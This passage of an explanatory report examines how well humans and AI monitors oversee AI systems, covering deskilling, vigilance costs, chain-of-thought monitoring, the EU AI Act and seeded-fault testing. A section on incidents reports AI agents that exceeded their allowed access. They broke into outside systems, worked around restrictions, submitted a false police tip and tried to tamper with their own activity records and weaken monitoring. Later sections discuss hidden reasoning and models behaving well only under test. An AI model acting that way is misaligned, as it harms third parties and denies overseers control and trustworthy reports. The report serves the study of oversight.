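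| Three months before the tool's introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Regular use of AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the doctors lost a fifth of their skill in three months. The detection rate depends on both how many patients have adenomas and how often the doctor finds them. If the patients in the second period were healthier in some way the records didn't capture, the rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill hadn't changed. Staffing, workload or patient scheduling at the centres could also have changed over the winter. There was no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without the tool.

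Even if AI use did cause the fall, it may have affected doctors' effort more than their ability. A doctor used to AI assistance might search less thoroughly without it, yet still recognise an adenoma in plain view as readily as before. In that case, a reminder might restore performance, while a loss of skill would need retraining.

Finding an adenoma without AI is also a different skill from catching the AI's mistakes, but the two overlap when the AI misses an adenoma, because the doctor then has to notice it unaided. This ability is k, the overseer's own knowledge, in the second worked illustration. Regular use of the AI could lower k while the doctor comes to depend more on its warnings.

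A stronger experiment would randomly assign doctors to use AI regularly or work without it, then test both groups on the same recorded examinations, including some with misleading AI advice. Repeating the test months later would show whether any loss of skill persists, grows or disappears after practice.

Reviewers of AI-written code may face a similar problem, since many learned to recognise bad code by writing code. The colonoscopy result makes this worth testing, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a different profession.

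### Why vigilance costs more as errors become rarer

An overseer who keeps all their skill may still stop using it. In a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, paying people to stay vigilant when checking AI output costs more as the AI's errors become rarer. This result is theoretical and doesn't measure what employers pay or how reviewers behave.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of reading an output carefully at $1, and the employer can't tell whether the reviewer has read it. The reviewer gets a premium for each output but loses it if an error they missed comes to light. Assume that careful reading catches every error and that every missed error eventually comes to light.

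If one output in ten contains an error, skipping the check carries a 10% chance of losing the premium. A premium of $10 is enough to make careful reading worthwhile. If one output in a thousand contains an error, the premium has to be $1,000:

premium needed = cost of careful reading / chance that the output contains an error

The employer has to pay the premium on nearly every output, including those the reviewer would have approved without looking. As the AI improves, a careful reviewer and a careless one produce almost the same record, so the employer has less information to tell them apart.

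Paying a bonus for each error caught would avoid part of this cost. The bonus would still have to rise from $10 to $1,000, but the employer would pay it much less often, so the average cost per output would remain $1. The reviewer would go long periods without earning anything and might start reporting doubtful cases in the hope of a bonus. Because each error caught would cost $1,000, checking would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least that much harm.

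Professional pride, concern for a patient or fear of a serious accident can keep real reviewers careful even when the financial incentive is weak. An employer can also insert known faults into the work, which makes errors more frequent and gives the reviewer regular feedback.

If vigilance does fall, improving the AI can leave more errors undetected. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10% of its outputs and a reviewer catches 90% of them, leaving undetected errors in 1% of outputs. A better AI makes errors in only 2% of outputs, but the reviewer, now less vigilant, catches 30% of them, leaving undetected errors in 1.4% of outputs.

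Legible evidence might help by making each check cheaper. In the first example, if an explanation cut the cost of careful reading from $1 to 10 cents, the necessary premium would also fall to a tenth. But this works only if the explanation makes the output easier to verify. If it only makes the reviewer feel confident, the reviewer would spend less time on each output but also check it less well.

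An AI monitor has an advantage over a human reviewer because it doesn't need to be paid to stay alert. But the person who checks its alarms can still become inattentive. When faults are rare, most of the alarms are false, and someone who has dismissed hundreds of them has little reason to read the next one carefully.

### Incidents in which nobody was watching

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into third-party systems during evaluations, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR published an investigation in August. Chain-of-thought monitors were reportedly not running on the affected evaluations, and the misbehaviour was discovered only after the models had compromised outside systems.

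If that account is right, the immediate failure was that nobody was looking at the reasoning. That doesn't show that the reasoning was legible, or that a monitor would have flagged the problem in time. Investigators could test this by running the monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere on the saved transcripts, mixed with transcripts from harmless runs and without information about how the incident ended.

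OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, lists expanded chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's new safeguards. This is a sensible response to a gap in monitoring coverage, but it would help less against a model that could plan the same actions without writing them down.

Anthropic disclosed a different set of incidents on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

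In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* covered the case in October. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A false tip on a police website is probably among the easier faults to recognise. A reviewer who saw the submission would need no knowledge of neural networks, and little of police work, to realise that a test shouldn't be sending it. A lack of skill is therefore an unlikely explanation for the two-month delay. More likely, nobody examined the relevant record soon enough. The delay alone can't prove this, because it includes the time taken to report the case as well as to find it, and a reviewer could have seen the record early and failed to act.

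UK AISI reported an incident of its own in August. In a small number of runs during a test of hacking ability, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task allowed. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most evaluation work after it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time and reconsidered how it designs them.

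The addition of real-time monitoring suggests that nobody had been watching those runs closely enough to intervene. The agents also had access they could misuse, and restricting it protects people even when the monitor fails.

In another case, UK AISI had accidentally made a hacking test impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information. An ordinary security control caught conspicuous network activity, so this is little evidence about anyone's ability to interpret the model's reasoning. The institute treats its monitor's counts of cheating as minimums because the monitor may have missed other attempts.

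OpenAI has also reported agents that tried to alter their own activity records and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. These agents left readable evidence even though they had a reason to hide what they were doing, but other cases may have gone undetected.

The public incidents therefore point mostly to missing or late monitoring, with little sign that overseers read the evidence and failed to understand it. This helps in deciding what to fix first, because running an existing monitor on every evaluation is easier than inventing a better one. But the incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often each kind of failure occurs. An incident becomes public only if someone finds evidence of it, so faults that left no readable trace are missing from the record. The reports also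 don't include the number of similar runs in which a monitor stopped the agent or missed what it did.

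## What must be shown before oversight can be relied on

Readable evidence and a skilled overseer achieve little if the overseer isn't watching or can't stop the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and proposes four conditions that a human overseer must meet to do this. The examples in the last column are invented.

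| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it could fail with the late-fee patch |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does, or its effects | The patch is already live, and the reviewer can only leave a comment |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it | The reviewer sees a lookup table and takes it for a settings file |
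| Self-control | The ability to choose the right action and carry it out | The reviewer is on the 200th alarm of the shift and has stopped reading |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk, with due weight to other people's interests | The reviewer earns a bonus for approving patches quickly |

Legibility and overseer skill both support epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list factors that help or hinder each condition, and they list an understandable system and interpretable outputs as helping epistemic access alone. Expertise can sometimes add causal power too. An engineer who knows how to undo a patch can do more than one who doesn't, but only if the employer has permitted it. Training can help with all four conditions, though lessons in reading an agent's reasoning won't remove a conflict of interest.

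In the c × s illustration, better evidence and more skill together raised detection from 20% to 72%. If the overseer can act in time on only half of the faults they detect, the same improvements raise the share of faults stopped from 10% to 36%.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They propose a different set of four conditions for overseeing agents: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. Knowledge and observation correspond roughly to skill and legibility, which Sterz and colleagues combine. The emphasis on timing is useful for agents, because a reviewer may fully understand the late-fee patch only after the bank has billed thousands of customers.

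Passi and Singh don't treat self-control or intentions as separate conditions. They put more responsibility on the companies that build and deploy agents, and warn that a user without the time or authority to intervene may end up taking the blame. Both lists are about people, but an AI monitor has similar requirements. It must run on the right activity, be able to block an action or alert someone who can, and not collude with the model it checks.

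### The five links in chain-of-thought monitoring

Davies and Bearman describe chain-of-thought monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose an indicator for each, which developers should publish.

| Condition | What can break it | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | It does the reasoning internally | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture |
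| People can read the text | It drifts into compressed, unnatural language | Average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The text reflects the real computation | The model justifies an answer afterwards or hides its reasoning | Scores on a set of faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is weak, colludes or is misled | Share of harmful behaviour that escapes detection |
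| The text adds something to what actions reveal | The text is too poor, or monitoring actions works well enough alone | Difference in detection with and without the text |

A failure early in the chain makes the later conditions largely irrelevant. If the late-fee agent plans its lookup table without writing anything down, even an excellent monitor has no plan to read. If it writes the plan in a private code, the text may be faithful but useless to the monitor. Suppose each of the first four conditions holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones hold. All four then hold in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases, and a perfect monitor would raise this only to 73%.

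The chain's faithfulness requirement is a little too strict, because a monitor can raise the right alarm even when the model's account is unfaithful, as in the leaked answer key example. The fifth condition can also fail for a harmless reason, if the monitor has become good enough to judge from actions alone.

Davies and Bearman's five conditions don't cover whether the monitor runs on all the activity it should. It would be sensible to check this first. OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident if it had been running.

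Davies and Bearman audited disclosures up to mid-October 2026 and rated OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as fully disclosing the fifth indicator and partly disclosing the other four. The companies use different tasks, conditions and measures, so readers still can't safely compare their results. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with evaluators who have deeper access, since most of the published results come from the developers' own tests.

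### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on both the company that provides a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. The three most relevant provisions are *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*.

Article 13 covers legibility by requiring providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances that could create risks. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and interpret its logs.

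Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

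Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. This comes closer to the four conditions than a requirement for transparency alone would, because authority gives the overseer causal power. Sterz and colleagues, who analysed the version that Parliament approved in 2024, found little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, although penalties may encourage people to take the work seriously.

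These articles set no minimum detection rate. Article 13 requires a provider to state the system's accuracy, which doesn't measure how often staff at a hospital or bank would catch its errors. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide case by case what "effective" oversight means.

None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two new dates:

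- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I.

One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

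### Testing an overseer with seeded faults

A deployer can test a particular pairing of system and overseer by seeding faults, or adding faults whose location and nature the testers know. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its engineers can catch bad patches from the late-fee agent. The testers prepare patches that contain hard-coded answers, rounding errors or mishandled leap years. They mix these with sound patches, including some that look suspicious.

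Each engineer judges some patches from the code and test results alone, and different patches of the same kinds with the agent's reasoning as well. Half of the engineers should do the part with the reasoning first, because otherwise improvement from practice could be mistaken for a benefit from the reasoning. The testers record sensitivity and the false-alarm rate for each condition, and report sensitivity separately for each kind of fault.

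An average across all faults could hide the most useful result, which is the kinds of fault that the model's reasoning helps the overseer catch. Reasoning might raise the number of hard-coded patches caught from 60 in 100 to 95, but leave the number of leap-year faults caught at 70 in 100. The bank could then rely on the reasoning to help catch hard-coded patches, but would need another check for leap-year faults, such as running the program on 29 February.

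Seeding faults to test an overseer is harder when the overseer can read the agent's reasoning. If the testers change a sound patch after the agent has finished, the reasoning will still describe the original code, and the mismatch may reveal the fault. If they tell the agent to write a bad patch, its reasoning may mention the instruction. A better method is to create conditions in which the agent produces the fault on its own, such as tests it can't pass honestly, and then confirm the fault independently.

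*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a large competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities without human help. They missed 14%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 25% if the planted flaws were an independent sample. They also found 18 real flaws, but their detection rate for real flaws can't be calculated because nobody knows how many they missed.

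### What a perfect score can support

If an overseer misses a proportion m of a certain kind of fault, the chance of missing none of n independent examples is

chance of a perfect score = (1 − m)ⁿ

If an overseer misses 1% of faults, the chance of catching all 300 in a test is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The chance is lower still at higher miss rates, so a perfect score supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence.

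The same method gives these limits for other results:

| Seeded faults | Missed | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Below 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | Below 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | Below 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | Below 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | Below 0.1% |

If the 300 faults consist of 100 of each kind, the 1% limit applies to that mixture. The engineers would have caught all 100 leap-year faults, which supports only a miss rate below 3% for faults of that kind.

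The faults also have to be independent. Testing 300 lookup tables that differ only in their invoice numbers is close to testing one fault 300 times. If the testers made ten near-copies of each of 30 faults, and an engineer who recognised one copy always recognised the other nine, a perfect score would support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 9.5%.

False alarms need their own test. If the engineers also passed all of 300 sound patches, their false-alarm rate could still be almost 1%.

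The most serious limit is that the result covers only faults like the seeded ones. Phi-3-mini, the small monitor that checked maths solutions, caught far fewer of gpt-oss-120b's natural errors than of the inserted ones. Ghanem proposes a ratio that helps describe this problem:

miss rate on the system's own faults / miss rate on faults seeded independently of it

With Phi-3-mini as the monitor, the ratio is about 2.9 for gpt-oss-120b and about 0.6 for QwQ-32B. Seeded tests alone would therefore make oversight of gpt-oss-120b look better than it is, and oversight of QwQ-32B look worse.

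Ghanem interprets a ratio above 1 as a sign that the system and its overseer fail in the same places. The ratio could also exceed 1 because the natural faults were subtler and would have fooled any overseer. Testing a second, unrelated overseer on both sets of faults would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the natural faults need reliable labels, which take a lot of work to produce and can't cover faults that nobody has found.

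### When to repeat the test

A test result describes one overseer checking one system on one kind of task, with a particular set of evidence. If any of these changes, the miss rate measured in the test may no longer apply.

A new model may leave fewer readable clues, as recent models have done, or make different mistakes. A new monitor may be more capable overall but worse at catching the bank's particular faults. Human overseers leave, their skills may fade, and those who have taken the test may remember its tricks. Moving the late-fee agent to tax calculations changes the mistakes it can make and the knowledge needed to recognise them.

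Small changes can also matter. The bank might switch from full reasoning to summaries, edit the monitor's instructions, or start blocking patches automatically instead of sending them to an engineer. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers disclose any important differences between the monitoring setup they tested and the one they use, and suggest publishing the indicators every quarter or with each model release.

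A short test can show that oversight has collapsed but may miss a moderate decline. Suppose the overseer's miss rate was 1% and the bank tests the overseer on 30 new faults after an update. If the miss rate has risen to 20%, the overseer has about a 0.1% chance of catching all 30. If it has risen to 5%, the chance is about 21%. The bank could use a short test to decide whether to pause the agent immediately, then run a full one before relying on the 1% figure again.

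Deployers can plan this only if they know when the system has changed. Article 13 will require providers to describe the changes they had already planned when they first assessed whether the system met the Act's requirements. A bank that uses a frequently updated model may also want its contract to require notice of other changes.

### Whether any method can give high assurance

Researchers disagree about whether oversight could ever show with high confidence that a very capable system is safe. The usual case for interpretability is that a deceptive system can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. If so, reading those internals might provide assurance that conversations and behavioural tests can't.

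Sceptics reply that interpretability has equally serious problems. Current tools capture only part of what happens inside a model, and nobody has a complete, correct account to check their output against. Much of a model's behaviour may depend on many small, untidy rules that a neat explanation leaves out. A capable system might also learn to compute in ways that the tools don't detect. Behavioural tests can also mislead, because a model may recognise a test and behave well only during it.

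The hardest problem is proving that something is absent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim, and an investigation finds such aims 60% of the time with no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.3%:

0.10 × 0.40 / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 0.043

An investigation that found 99% of hidden aims would reduce the chance of an undetected one to about 0.1%. But to show that they miss only 1%, investigators would need to find the hidden aim in every one of about 300 independent examples like the one they fear. Nobody has those examples for a system much more capable than any before it. Investigators can plant aims in today's models, but AuditBench and the CHIVE experiments give reason to doubt that success with planted behaviour carries over to behaviour that arises by itself.

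On the sceptical view, developers should use interpretability as one layer of protection among several, as OpenAI does with probes. Even an unreliable tool is useful if it catches faults that other methods miss or suggests a hypothesis that investigators can test another way.

Others are more hopeful that better tools and trained assistants can close the gap, since, as Transluce argues, many faults are hard to find but easy to confirm. Large numbers of automated researchers might also discover methods that people haven't thought of, or inspect parts of a model that human teams would need centuries to inspect.

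Software verification offers some support for this view. A mathematical proof that the late-fee program follows the correct formula for every valid invoice would rule out the lookup table. The reviewer wouldn't need to find the fault or trust the agent's reasoning or motives. But as Ghanem points out, formal methods provide this assurance only for the kinds of fault they cover, and a program can pass every check against a wrong specification. If the bank's formula mistakenly left out compounding, a program with the same omission could still be proved to match it.

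There is no comparable specification for "has no harmful aims". The disagreement therefore depends largely on Transluce's claim that such questions break down into checkable parts. Nobody has shown that checking the parts would give a trustworthy verdict on a very capable system. The sceptics have the stronger case about existing methods, but their prediction about future methods is much less certain, especially if AI systems do most of the research.

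### Whether layers fail independently

Several imperfect layers can give strong protection if they fail independently. If each of three overseers misses 10% of faults, all three miss only 0.1%. Ghanem gives a formula for the chance that an agent produces a flaw and its checker misses it. The same mathematics applies to two overseers who look for the same faults:

chance that both miss = (first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance

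The covariance measures how much the two overseers tend to struggle with the same faults. It is zero if one overseer's difficulty with a fault is unrelated to the other's.

Suppose half of the faults are easy to catch and half are hard. Each overseer misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. Even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, two overseers both miss 1.6% of faults, instead of the 1% expected if all faults were equally hard to catch. Three overseers all miss about 0.3%, instead of 0.1%. If 5% of faults leave no evidence that any overseer can read, adding overseers will never bring the combined miss rate below 5%.

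People also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Ghanem describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. AI overseers may be even more alike, because many models learn from overlapping data. Ghanem cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that language models' errors become more correlated as the models grow more capable. Two 2026 experiments with coding agents also found substantial shared failures. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether models that write, defend and test the same software all fail together.

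Using a monitor from another company is therefore only a partial remedy. Layers of oversight are more likely to miss different faults if they rely on different kinds of evidence. For example, one layer could read the model's reasoning, another could check its calculations and a third could watch network traffic. Some combinations could do better than layers whose misses are independent. If two overseers each miss 10% of faults, together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, and none if they never miss the same fault.

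A person who sees an AI monitor's verdict before examining a patch may repeat the monitor's mistake. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers form their own judgement first. This takes more time, so a bank might reserve it for patches that could do serious harm.

The bank can test the layers together by running each on the same seeded faults without showing it the others' verdicts. If two layers each miss 30 of 300 faults, and their misses are independent, about three faults should get past both. If 12 do, the combined miss rate is 4%, four times what the bank would have calculated from the separate results. Even a low number of shared misses would apply only to ordinary faults, because a system trying to avoid detection could favour the kinds that every layer tends to miss.
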